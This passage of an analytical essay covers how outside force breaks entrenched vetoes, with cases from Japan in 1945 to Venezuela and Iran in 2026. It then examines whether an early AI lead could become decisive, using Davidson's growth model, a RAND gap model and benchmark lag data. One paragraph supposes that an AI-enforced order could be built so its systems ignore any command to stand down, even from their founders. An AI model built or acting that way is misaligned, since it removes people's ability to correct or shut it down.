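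An atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August. The Soviet Union declared war on 8 August and invaded Japanese-held Manchuria early the next day. The six met that morning and learned during the meeting that a second bomb had struck Nagasaki. By then all of them were willing to surrender on some terms. Prime Minister Suzuki Kantarō, the foreign minister and Yonai, who had returned as navy minister, asked only that the emperor keep his position. The army minister, Anami Korechika, and both chiefs of staff also wanted Japan to disarm its own troops, try its own war criminals and accept little or no occupation, which would have left the army in charge of its own future.

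Three of the six members of Japan's Supreme War Council rejected any offer the Allies might have accepted, so the war continued by default. Tsebelis would call this an empty winset. The full cabinet was divided as well. Shortly before midnight, Prime Minister Suzuki convened a conference in the palace air-raid shelter and asked Emperor Hirohito to choose, an almost unprecedented request. The emperor was formally sovereign, but by convention he approved whatever his ministers had already agreed. At about two in the morning he sided with the foreign minister, and the cabinet then adopted his choice.

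The American reply placed the emperor under the authority of the Allied commander and left Japan's eventual form of government to its people. The council split again over whether this was acceptable, and on 14 August Hirohito had to intervene a second time. Anami could still have stopped the surrender by resigning, because the cabinet would have fallen and left nobody authorised to accept the terms. Some of his officers urged him to resign, but he told them the emperor had decided, and he signed.

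That night a group of officers led by Major Hatanaka Kenji murdered the commander of the Imperial Guards division, forged orders in his name and occupied the palace. They searched for the recording in which Hirohito announced the surrender but could not find it. The general commanding the Tokyo region persuaded the guards to return to their barracks, and Hatanaka shot himself. Anami killed himself early on 15 August, and the radio broadcast the recording at noon.

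So the veto survived, unused, until the end of the war. Allied force had made it ruinous to use, but the army's leaders gave way only after the emperor, whom officers had sworn to obey, ordered them to. The American reply may also have made conceding easier, since it did not abolish the throne.

### The bombs or the Soviet invasion

Historians disagree about whether the atomic bombs or the Soviet invasion did more to move the emperor and his ministers. In *Racing the Enemy* (2005), Tsuyoshi Hasegawa gives more weight to the invasion. Japan's leaders had hoped that Moscow would mediate a better peace, and the army's plan for a last battle on the home islands assumed Soviet neutrality. The invasion on 9 August ended both prospects. The council of six had not met to discuss Hiroshima in the three days after the bomb fell, but it met within hours of the invasion. Robert Pape, the critic of sanctions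 research discussed earlier, had also argued in 1993 that Japan surrendered because its defence plan had become hopeless, not because its civilians were suffering.

Sadao Asada argued in a 1998 article that the atomic bomb led Japan to surrender. On 8 August, before the Soviet attack, Hirohito told his foreign minister that the new weapon made it impossible to continue the war, and that the war must end soon. Asada adds that the bomb let the army save face, because officers could blame defeat on enemy science rather than their own failure. The emperor mentioned "a new and most cruel bomb" in his broadcast to the public, but in his message to the troops two days later he mentioned Soviet entry and left out the bomb.

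Each message suited its audience, so neither settles the matter. The two shocks came within three days, so nobody can observe how Japan would have responded to only one. Yonai privately called both gifts from heaven, because they let Japan surrender without admitting that conditions at home had made it necessary. Anami and the chiefs of staff still held out for four conditions after both shocks. The men who changed course already wanted peace, and outside force seems to have worked mainly by strengthening them against colleagues whose views it hardly changed.

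### How the occupation removed the veto

The surrender did not change the rule about service ministers. General Douglas MacArthur arrived at the end of August as Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers, and by the end of the year he had more than 350,000 American troops in the country. He governed through the existing Japanese government, and in late 1945 he had it abolish the army and navy ministries. The occupation also removed about 200,000 people from public life, most of them former officers. An international tribunal in Tokyo tried 28 wartime leaders, and the Allies hanged seven of them, including Tōjō and Hirota.

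When a Japanese committee proposed only modest changes to the constitution, MacArthur's staff wrote a new one in about a week in February 1946. The Diet, Japan's parliament, debated and amended it that summer, and it took effect in May 1947. Several provisions blocked the military's old veto. Article 9 renounces war and forbids Japan to maintain armed forces. Article 66 requires the prime minister and other ministers to be civilians, and Article 68 lets the prime minister dismiss any of the ministers. The emperor became a symbol without powers of government, so no general could claim to answer to him instead of the cabinet.

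It was lucky that the drafters did not rely on Article 9 alone. After the Korean War began in 1950, the United States wanted Japan to rearm, and in 1954, two years after the occupation ended, Japan set up its Self-Defence Forces. Japan now has what most people would call an army, despite a constitution that appears to forbid one. But its generals cannot serve in the cabinet, so they cannot bring down a government by refusing to join it.

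The Allies dissolved the organisation that could overrule Japan's ruling class but left much of that class in place. Hirohito stayed on the throne until he died in 1989, and most civil servants kept their jobs. Kishi Nobusuke, a minister in Tōjō's wartime cabinet, spent three years in prison as a suspected war criminal and became prime minister in 1957.

### Olson on what defeat clears away

The economist Mancur Olson thought that defeat had also removed many smaller vetoes. In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), he argued that stable societies accumulate cartels, trade associations, unions and other groups that lobby for favours and resist changes that would cost them money. Such groups take decades to organise and rarely dissolve.

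Their small size makes them harmful. Suppose that a policy brings a group a gain *G* and costs society as a whole *L*, and that the group's members bear a share *s* of the cost. The group benefits whenever *G* is greater than *sL*, or

*L* / *G* < 1 / *s*.

A group that bears 1 per cent of society's losses will support policies that destroy up to a hundred times what it gains. A group that makes up half of society would stop when the loss reached twice its gain, because it would bear half the loss itself.

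Olson argued that dictatorship, defeat and occupation had swept away these groups in Japan and West Germany, while Britain's had survived the war intact. Between 1950 and 1973, income per person grew by about 8 per cent a year in Japan and 5 per cent in West Germany, compared with about 2.5 per cent in Britain. Japan's land reform is a good example. Officials in the agriculture ministry had wanted to transfer land to tenants since before the war, but landlords and their allies in the Diet had weakened every serious proposal. Under the occupation, the share of farmland worked by tenants fell from nearly half to about a tenth.

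Critics offer a simpler explanation for the growth figures. Japan and West Germany had skilled workers and ruined factories, and countries in that position usually grow quickly while they rebuild. The economic historian Rolf Dumke concluded in 1990 that reconstruction explained much of West Germany's advantage. Chalmers Johnson's *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982) points to continuity, because many of the officials who guided Japanese industry after the war had directed it during the war. The occupation also created new interest groups. Farmers who gained land joined cooperatives that became one of Japan's most powerful lobbies and protected expensive domestic rice for decades.

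The American South also fits Olson's argument poorly. The Union defeated it in 1865 and abolished slavery, the foundation of its planters' wealth, but the region remained much poorer than the North for three generations. Olson replied that it did eventually grow faster, but after such a long delay, many other causes could explain that growth.

Some later research supports the general idea. In 2011 Acemoglu, Robinson and two co-authors found that, in the second half of the nineteenth century, urbanisation was faster in the parts of Germany where French armies had abolished guilds and feudal dues after the Revolution. Michael Kopsidis and Daniel Bromley dispute this, partly because they think the study misdates the reforms. Either way, the French abolished the guilds' privileges as well as dismissing princes, and nobody in this debate claims that deposing a prince would have been enough.

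### What happened in other countries

Japan is a famous case because it went well. Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten compiled a data set of 107 occasions since 1816 when one government forcibly removed another state's effective leader and left the state formally sovereign, according to Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*. The first is Austria's removal of revolutionaries from the government of the Two Sicilies in 1821, and the last is the overthrow of Saddam Hussein. *Forced to Be Free?* (Monten and Downes, 2013) statistically examines the seventy twentieth-century cases.

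Comparing these countries with all others would mislead, because foreign armies do not choose their targets at random. Suppose that 30 per cent of rich autocracies and 5 per cent of poor ones become democracies within ten years, whether or not they are invaded. If nine in ten invaded countries are poor, but only half of the other autocracies are, then 7.5 per cent of the invaded countries and 17.5 per cent of the others will become democracies. Invasion would seem to cut the chance of democracy by more than half even though it had no effect. Downes and Monten therefore matched each target with countries that had similar domestic conditions but no foreign intervention.

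Countries with imposed regime change gained little democracy compared with similar countries without it, and were no more likely to become consolidated democracies. Downes and Monten's policy brief, *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, adds that democratic interveners did no better than authoritarian ones, and that the United States did no better than other democracies. A Cato Institute review of research reports that only three of the 28 American cases in Downes and Monten's data produced a lasting democracy.

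Interventions that removed the leader but left the wider institutions alone were the least likely to bring democracy. The new leader often had few supporters at home, depended on the foreign patron and would not risk a free election. Interventions that also built institutions, for instance by sponsoring elections, did better, but only in countries that were already fairly rich, socially homogeneous or experienced in representative government.

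The evidence that institution-building helps is weaker than it first looks. Peceny notes that the association is strong across all 6,618 observations in the data set but reaches only the 10 per cent level of significance in the matched comparison. An association that strong would appear by chance up to one time in ten if institution-building had no effect, and researchers usually set the limit at one in twenty. Peceny also thinks the definition leaves out many relevant cases. It excludes the foreign intervention that ended Bosnia's civil war, and American pressure on allied governments in the Philippines and El Salvador, because no outsider deposed a leader there. Some of the missing cases were successes and others were failures, so he can't tell whether including them would strengthen or weaken the result.

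Japan and West Germany had nearly everything that Downes and Monten associate with success. Both had industrial economies, capable civil services and little ethnic division. Germany had been a democracy until 1933, and parties had led most of Japan's cabinets between 1918 and 1932. The political scientist David Edelstein adds that the Soviet threat made both populations willing to tolerate an American garrison and gave the United States a reason to keep one there. Countries such as France and Belgium are weaker examples of success because the Allies only restored democracies that Germany had interrupted.

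James Dobbins and his colleagues at RAND instead hold that the most important factor is effort, measured in time, manpower and money. The two explanations are hard to separate, because the United States made its greatest efforts in two countries that were unusually well prepared. Iraq is the best test of effort without those conditions. About 4,500 American soldiers and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died, but ten years after the invasion Iraq was barely more democratic than before by Freedom House's ratings. Effort was probably necessary in Japan, but Iraq suggests that it is not enough elsewhere.

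Force does not even guarantee a new ruler. During the Cold War, covert American operations replaced the leader in 39 per cent of cases and open ones in 66 per cent, according to figures from the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke cited in the Cato review.

### Venezuela after Maduro

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas that lasted a few hours. They flew him to New York to face charges of drug trafficking and narcoterrorism, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over. Within days, *Why the United States Shouldn't Run Venezuela*, in the Journal of Democracy, noted that Maduro's regime remained intact.

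President Trump announced that the United States would "run" Venezuela. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, later said this meant running policy towards Venezuela, according to CSIS's *From Regime Change to Regime Management*. The United States had ships, aircraft and special forces nearby but no army to govern the country. Washington seemed to expect the threat of further strikes to make the remaining officials cooperate, according to MIT Security Studies Program's *Making sense of the US military operation in Venezuela*. Brookings reported that Trump said elections would not come soon.

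In the voting example from the first section, replacing player A made reform possible because the newcomer had different wishes, but in Caracas the newcomer, Rodríguez, was the old player's deputy. The raid also added a veto player, because the United States could now punish decisions it disliked, and adding one never makes agreement easier by itself. American threats could still bring change by making refusal worse for Rodríguez, as outside pressure does elsewhere, but they would push her towards whatever Washington wanted most.

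Juan Miguel Matheus warned in the Journal of Democracy that autocrats might survive by serving foreign economic and strategic interests. Research by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and George Downs gives his warning some support. They argue that even interveners that officially want democracy prefer pliant leaders, because an elected leader has to please voters.

By late October the United States had adopted a plan for Rodríguez to leave the presidency vacant in 2027, according to RTVE's *EE.UU. busca que Delcy Rodríguez deje vacante la presidencia en 2027* (2026). The opposition leader María Corina Machado had returned to Venezuela and offered to negotiate. La República's *El líder venezolano se compromete a celebrar elecciones mientras Machado ejerce presión* (2026) described this as making the question of a vote more urgent. On 29 October Rodríguez promised elections under a renewed electoral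 authority but set no date, as Martinez (2026) reported in *Venezuela Promises Vote but Names No Date*.

On 10 November, Rubio said he expected new Supreme Court judges by mid-December and a "non-political" electoral council soon afterwards, according to Europa Press' *Rubio ve cerca la creación de un consejo electoral* (2026). The council could declare the presidency vacant, which would start a six-month period for holding the election. He expected the vote in the third quarter of 2027, according to Otero's *Rubio dice que en diciembre estarán las instituciones básicas para las elecciones* (2026). On 7 December, Cooperativa's *La desatada campaña presidencial de Delcy Rodríguez y Corina Machado* (2026) reported that Rodríguez and Machado were campaigning hard but that the race still had no timetable or American approval.

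If Venezuelans do vote freely in 2027, the raid and the pressure that followed it will deserve part of the credit. The evidence from Japan suggests that Rubio's plan is sensible to begin with the courts and the electoral council. But the plan does not mention the army, and Rodríguez's government would have to carry out much of it even though its purpose is to replace that government. By comparison, eleven months after Japan surrendered, its army no longer existed, women had voted for the first time, and the Diet was debating the new constitution.

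### Iran after Khamenei

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, in what Trump called Operation Epic Fury (Jackson 2026, *An Unlearned Lesson*). The first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who had held the highest office since 1989. Under Iran's constitution, a temporary council takes over a dead leader's duties until the Assembly of Experts, a body of elected clerics, chooses a successor. Khamenei's son Mojtaba had the post within about a week, according to Hafezi and McDowall (2026, *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*).

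Mojtaba Khamenei had himself survived an airstrike with serious wounds. *Iran's disfigured supreme leader remains invisible six months into an existential war* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) reported that Iranians had neither seen nor heard him six months into the war. The war had also badly damaged an already fragile economy. The system was still fighting at the end of August, though it should have collapsed if it had depended on one man's decisions.

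*Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession* (Perry, 2026) cites former Iranian and Israeli intelligence figures who said that the Revolutionary Guards might now dominate the most important decisions. The Guards are a separate military force that the revolutionaries founded in 1979 to protect the new order. If they are right, the strike that killed Khamenei passed much of his power to an armed organisation, leaving Iran closer to Japan before 1945 than after. But outsiders have little direct evidence of who decides what in Tehran.

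Iran is also one of the revolutionary regimes that Levitsky and Way found unusually hard to break, so its survival for six months is not very surprising and does not prove that bombing will fail in the end. Germany fought on for years under Allied bombing and collapsed when armies crossed its borders. But no army had occupied Tehran, and air power alone had not enabled anyone to dismiss the Guards or write a constitution.

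### Replacing the organisation

Panama shows how much it can matter whether force removes a leader or replaces an organisation. The Loop's *Regime change in Venezuela* compares Maduro with Manuel Noriega, the Panamanian ruler whom American troops pursued in December 1989. Noriega hid in the Vatican's embassy for ten days and then went to prison in the United States, so his fate resembled Maduro's quite closely. But more than 20,000 American troops had invaded Panama, and on the night they attacked, Guillermo Endara took the oath as president. He had evidently won the election that Noriega annulled that May. His government dissolved the army, and Panama has chosen its presidents in competitive elections ever since.

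| Case | Person at the top | Organisation behind the rules | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1945 | Emperor stayed, without powers | Army and navy ceased to exist | Lasting democracy |
| Panama, 1989 | Noriega lost power | Army ceased to exist | Lasting democracy |
| Iraq, 2003 | Saddam lost power | Army and ruling party ceased to exist | Elections and civil war |
| Venezuela, 2026 | Maduro lost power | Remained | No election date by early December |
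| Iran, 2026 | Khamenei died | Remained | System in place after six months |

Venezuela's opposition had a strong claim to have won the 2024 election, much as Endara had in Panama. The two cases differed partly because the US government made different choices, and partly because Venezuela, with about ten times as many people as Panama had, would need a far larger occupation.

Replacing the organisation can itself lead to violence, as it did in Iraq. In May 2003 the American occupation authority dissolved the Iraqi army and barred senior members of the ruling party from public jobs. Hundreds of thousands of men with military training lost their pay, and some joined the insurgency. More than 40 per cent of countries have a civil war within ten years of an imposed regime change, according to an essay by Downes excerpted in Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work*. Many of these countries were already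 unstable, so the invader is not responsible for all of the wars.

Peic and Reiter, in *Foreign-Imposed Regime Change, State Power and Civil War Onset, 1920–2004*, find that imposed regime change hardly ever causes a civil war unless it comes with a war between states and replaces institutions as well as the leader. The measures most likely to end an entrenched veto are thus also the most likely to cause a civil war. An outsider who only wants to limit bloodshed has a reason to leave the old organisation alone, and the United States may have reasoned this way in Caracas.

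Japan went through a devastating war and a complete change of institutions without a civil war. Its government demobilised millions of soldiers, far more than Iraq had, so dissolving an army does not always produce an insurgency. Japan's police and ministries kept working, and the emperor had told the troops to stop fighting. Iraq's state largely collapsed within weeks, and nobody its soldiers respected asked them to accept the occupation.

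A political order enforced by AI systems might be harder to change by force than any of these. If the systems followed a constitution and not a person, killing the founders would accomplish as little as killing Khamenei did, and outsiders would have to disable every working copy of the systems. They might look for someone like Hirohito, who could order the systems to stand down. But founders who feared coercion would have good reason to build systems that ignored any such command, even from the founders themselves.

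## Would an early lead in AI widen until no rival could contest it?

Outside pressure costs money, whether it takes the form of armies, embargoes or refuge for emigrants. A leader in AI could therefore escape it without fighting if its economy grew so large that no other country could afford to oppose it. Most technological leads have faded, because rivals copied the technology. Two recent studies examine when a lead in AI would last, and by late 2026 there was some evidence of how closely followers were keeping up.

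### Growth that keeps speeding up

Tom Davidson set out the case for a widening lead in an August 2025 essay for Forethought. National economies have usually grown exponentially, by a roughly constant percentage each year. If one country has twice another's output and both grow by 3 per cent a year, the first will still have twice as much in a century.

AGI could change this. At present a country cannot use extra output to produce more workers quickly. With capable AI and robots it could, and those workers would produce more output, which could be used to build still more of them. Growth would then become superexponential, with the growth rate rising over time. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

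He illustrates the idea with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is an economy's output at the start, *t* is the number of years since then and *k* is a constant. At every moment the growth rate equals *k* times current output, so a larger economy always grows faster than a smaller one. Take two economies with outputs of 100 and 50, and set *k* at 0.0003. The first then starts by growing at 3 per cent a year and the second at 1.5 per cent.

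| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 20 | 250 | 71 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 91 | 11 |
| 33 | 10,000 | 99 | 101 |

Both economies follow the same growth path, with the smaller one always 33 years behind. Growth is slow at first, so the delay leaves the smaller economy with half its rival's output. Once growth is fast, the same delay leaves it with about a hundredth, even though its own output has doubled.

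Four months after the last row, the equation gives the larger economy infinite output. This is impossible, so the equation can describe growth only until energy, materials or something else runs short. But the argument does not depend on output becoming infinite. In a milder example of Davidson's, one country's economy is 50 per cent larger than another's, which puts it about 14 years ahead at today's growth rates. If growth later sped up until output doubled every two years, that 14-year lead would equal seven doublings. The leader's economy would be 128 times larger and would produce more than 99 per cent of the two countries' combined output.

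### Why the leader would need half the world's output

The equation leaves out trade between countries. Countries that trade grow together, so the size of a trading bloc matters more than the size of any member. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while everyone else continued, the rest of the world would have three times its output and would outgrow it. Only a country or bloc with more than half of world output could stop trading with the rest of the world and still pull ahead.

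Davidson thinks the leader in AI might come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1 per cent to 8 per cent. An eightfold rise in American output relative to everyone else's would give the United States about 70 per cent of the world total, and the same rise would give China two-thirds. The comparison is generous, because Britain started from such a small share and took four centuries. A bloc could start closer to half. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5 per cent of world output, so the departure of any one of them would put the rest below half.

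No country makes everything it needs to grow, as the supply of advanced chips shows. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might reduce every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with 60 per cent of the world economy would still have 60 per cent, and fast growth would soon make up the loss. An economy that doubles every year would recover in about 19 months, compared with about 37 years at 3 per cent annual growth. He considers it more plausible that the leader would withdraw from trade gradually, or make a trade deal in which it uses the threat of withdrawal to protect its lead.

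This answer assumes that the break would hurt everyone equally. Suppose the leader starts with 60 units of output and the rest of the world with 40. If the leader loses two-thirds and the others lose only half, each side ends up with 20, and the leader no longer has a majority. The country that depends most on advanced chips might well suffer the larger loss.

A coalition might also split. If 51 equal members out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25, so anyone who joins the first coalition may end up outside the second. Davidson replies that a shared ideology might hold a coalition together, or that its members might use AI to make binding promises. A single country faces less risk of splitting because its government can stop half of it from breaking away.

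### Whether followers could copy fast enough

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. A leader has to discover each new technology, but followers can buy the product, take it apart or read about it. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods by adopting technology that already existed. AI companies also reveal a lot when they advertise. OpenAI's 2024 announcement of o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering, included a chart of how its performance rose with computing time. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build.

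A government that wanted its economy to outgrow the rest of the world's would have to forbid many sales that made its own citizens richer. When an American firm sells an advanced robot to a German firm, the American firm is paid for the robot, but other German firms can also learn from it without paying. The sale benefits both firms but reduces the American share of future world output. American companies would compete to make such sales, and a ban would cost them revenue and might send their customers to Chinese rivals.

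The location of factories makes diffusion still harder to stop. Most of the world's workers, machines and raw materials are outside the United States, and AI would be most valuable when combined with them. American AI systems might therefore direct German workers in German plants, for example. The first advanced robots would then be in Germany, where they would build the next generation. A single American AI company could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains, but if several companies competed, most of the gains might go to the Germans.

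Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading to other countries. He thinks this effort would most likely come from a bloc of the United States and its allies, which would extend today's controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also attempt it. An elected American government would find it harder to justify shutting out other democracies and making its own citizens poorer.

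Even without such an effort, copying might be too slow to help. If AI made research a hundred times faster, the leader would achieve in six months what now takes fifty years. A human engineer who spent those six months taking apart one of the leader's products would finish with a design that was decades out of date at today's pace of progress. Followers with powerful AI could work much faster, so the outcome depends on whether they have it while progress is fastest. Getting it a year later may not be enough.

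A company would find it easier than a country to refuse sales that helped its rivals, because one management makes the decisions. But it would start much further behind the rest of the world in capital. Davidson imagines a company that has a monopoly on the best AI, owns $1 trillion of factories and machines, and has nine months before a competitor catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of capital, so the company would have to double its own stock every month to overtake it. Davidson expects capital to double about once a year just after AGI arrives, and at that rate the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later decided that the company's chances were somewhat better, since by then its AI would have improved well beyond AGI. He still thinks it unlikely to succeed, and governments would have strong reasons to intervene.

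### How resources in space could preserve a lead

A leader that kept its technology secret would eventually run out of important things to discover. Others would then catch up, and its share of world output would fall. Davidson argues that the leader could prevent this by using its temporary lead to take resources that nobody yet owns, such as the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the earth. A country that produced 90 per cent of world output and took 90 per cent of the solar system's resources would keep roughly that share even after everyone had the same technology.

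It is less clear that a country could use space to become dominant in the first place. A country with 60 per cent of world output might take only 60 per cent of the resources in space, which would leave its position unchanged. It would gain more if the first to arrive could keep others out. Rivals that foresaw this would have good reason to act while they still could, perhaps through war or sabotage, which Davidson deliberately leaves out of his analysis. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space, but it would restrain a dominant country only if somebody could enforce it.

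### How gaps feed one another

Sytsma's RAND model of decisive economic advantage reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. It does not require a leader to have half of world output, and a lead can widen even if AI does not improve itself. The model follows three gaps between a leading bloc and a follower. The technology gap, *x*, measures how much more capable the leader's AI systems are. The deployment gap, *z*, measures how much more widely the leader uses AI in its economy. The hardware gap, *h*, measures how much more computing capacity the leader has for running AI. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means the two blocs are level.

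Once the leader's initial head start has faded, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the first two gaps change each year as follows:

change in *x* = *λx* · *x* + *β* · *z*

change in *z* = *ρ* · *x* + *λz* · *z*

The two *λ* terms give the rate at which each gap changes by itself, and they are negative when copying and competition erode it. *β* is learning by doing, the extent to which wider use supplies data and experience that improve the technology. *ρ* is the extent to which better technology leads to wider use. If both *λ* terms are negative, the gaps grow without limit when

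*βρ* > *λxλz*.

If the deployment gap is held at 1, learning by doing widens the technology gap until copying removes as much as learning adds, at *β* divided by the size of *λx*. A technology gap of that size can support a deployment gap of *βρ* / *λxλz*. If this is more than 1, the loop has produced a bigger gap than it started with, and both gaps keep growing.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can use AI only as widely as its computing capacity allows. The important feedback loop then runs through income, because a richer bloc can buy more hardware. *μ* is the rate at which an income gap turns into extra hardware, and *λh* is the rate at which the hardware gap changes on its own. If investment responds quickly to productivity, the gaps grow when *βμ* > *λx*(*λh* + *μ*). Three of Sytsma's illustrative cases show how the two conditions work.

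| Case | Hardware plentiful: *βρ* against *λxλz* | Hardware scarce: *βμ* against *λx*(*λh* + *μ*) |
|---|---|---|
| Development flywheel | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 against 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04; gaps grow | 0.09 against 0.02; gaps grow |
| Stable gap | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 against 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225; gaps grow | 0.01 against 0.015; gaps shrink |
| Scaling wall | 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 against 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625; gaps shrink | 0.0005 against 0.06; gaps shrink |

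The flywheel case is the most surprising, because the lead widens even though copying is fast and an AI system is only about as productive as a human worker. It widens because use and quality strongly reinforce each other. In the stable case, a shortage of hardware keeps the lead from growing but hardly helps the follower catch up. By the model's equations, a leader four times as rich as the follower would still be roughly twice as rich after thirty years.

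In an intelligence explosion, the technology gap widens by itself, so *λx* is positive and *λxλz* is negative. *βρ* is then always greater than *λxλz*, so the gaps always grow.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these terms, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values chosen at random from wide ranges. The two blocs converged in about 20 per cent of them. In about half, the leader became at least a hundred times richer than the follower within twenty years, which would require its economy to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. Of the simulations with a hundredfold gap, 96 per cent included an intelligence explosion.

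The length of the head start hardly affected whether the blocs converged, but it did affect how wide the gap between them grew. When investment responded quickly, a 3-month head start led to a hundredfold gap in 46 per cent of simulations, and a 24-month head start did so in 62 per cent.

Sytsma then let the follower respond once the leader was five times richer. The most forceful response, strong denial, combined tight limits on the leader's supply of advanced chips with measures to slow its expansion of computing capacity. This prevented a hundredfold gap in 11.5 per cent of the cases with an intelligence explosion and in 92.8 per cent of the others. Keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, even in its strong form, prevented only 0.8 and 19.3 per cent of these gaps respectively. Acting earlier helped, but even early, strong denial failed in about three-quarters of the explosion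 cases.

The 92.8 per cent figure deserves some caution because it comes from only about 80 simulations. It also assumes the follower can carry out the policy, but China could not easily cut off the United States' supply of advanced chips.

### Why shares of simulations are not probabilities

The share depends on the ranges from which Sytsma chose the values. He made them wide to explore many possibilities and does not claim that every value within them is equally likely to be true, so the share does not mean that AI has a 50 per cent chance of producing a hundredfold gap.

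The range for *λx* matters most. It runs from −0.30 to 0.50, and all values in between are equally likely in the simulations. Five-eighths of the range is above zero, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 simulations contained an intelligence explosion from the start. Of these, 1,942, or about 78 per cent, produced a hundredfold gap, compared with only 82, or about 5 per cent, of the remaining 1,500 or so. If an intelligence explosion had a 10 per cent chance and the rest of the model stayed the same, the probability of a hundredfold gap would therefore be about 13 per cent.

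The upper limit of 0.50 is partly a guess. Sytsma started from an estimate of how much automation could speed up AI research. He then assumed that half of software progress matters for the quality of technology in general, and that the leader keeps a quarter of its extra speed after rivals copy it. If the leader kept only a tenth, the limit would be about 0.2, and about 40 per cent of the simulations would contain an explosion instead of 62.5 per cent.

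There is even less evidence for *β* and *ρ*, which can take any value from 0 to 1. If neither could exceed 0.1, *βρ* would be at most 0.01, and most simulations without an explosion would converge. Other values have some basis in experience. Sytsma used the spread of smartphones to estimate how quickly deployment gaps close, and the time it takes to build chip factories and data centres to estimate how quickly hardware gaps close.

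The model also keeps each rate constant, although a wider gap gives followers more to copy. If followers copied faster as the gap grew, the gap might become very large and then stop growing. Sytsma assumes that AI systems reliably do what their operators want, and he leaves out alliances and most trade. His simulations are better evidence of which conditions matter than of how likely any outcome is. By far the most important condition is whether a technological lead reinforces itself.

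### How far ahead the leaders were in late 2026

No American laboratory had a large public lead over the others in late 2026. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a Capabilities Index. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on this index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra was ahead in mathematics and Fable in software engineering. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had drawn level with Fable 5.1 by late October, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

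Two newer models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, topped the index in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested them and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models on sale therefore still seemed some way from fully automating research, the usual starting point for an intelligence explosion.

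This suggests that a company's lead over a domestic rival usually lasts months at most. It is weaker evidence about rival countries, because American laboratories can hire each other's staff and buy the same chips. Open-weight models are better evidence of how AI spreads across borders. Anyone can download their weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and the best of these models are Chinese.

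Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model had first matched its score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier leading open-weight models had been between 71 and 130 days behind when they were released, so the lag had not changed dramatically since 2024.

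Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its index. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in October, according to Mantell and Stewart's newsletter. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the fairer comparison. All these figures may understate the leaders' advantage, because laboratories can withhold their strongest models.

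The leaders' advantage can keep growing even if the lag stays constant. In Davidson's argument, the smaller economy stays the same number of years behind and falls further behind in output only because growth speeds up. If AI progress became twice as fast, a four-month lag would have to shrink to two months for the gap in capability to stay the same.

Some evidence suggests that followers were gaining. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared models by the length of the tasks they could complete, and found open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. That length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But small errors in either rate would change that estimate greatly, and Mozilla campaigns for open software.

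### Distillation and learning from users

Followers may be close partly because they learn from the leaders' models through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this on an industrial scale. In a joint advisory, the agencies allege that the companies have extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, from American models since at least late 2024. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, reports that the agencies also listed the models they say each company targeted.

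The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they object to its use to extract restricted capabilities in breach of American companies' terms. They describe it as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy and say it makes development much faster and cheaper. The American government has an interest in attributing Chinese progress to copying, and the advisory does not establish how far behind the Chinese companies would be without distillation.

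If the accusation is right, diffusion is strong but depends on access. A follower that learns from a leader's outputs can stay close behind, but it may fall back if the leader stops selling to the public. Davidson points out that the leader would lose revenue by withdrawing from the market. It might accept that loss if it could make more money by using its best AI itself, or if its government insisted.

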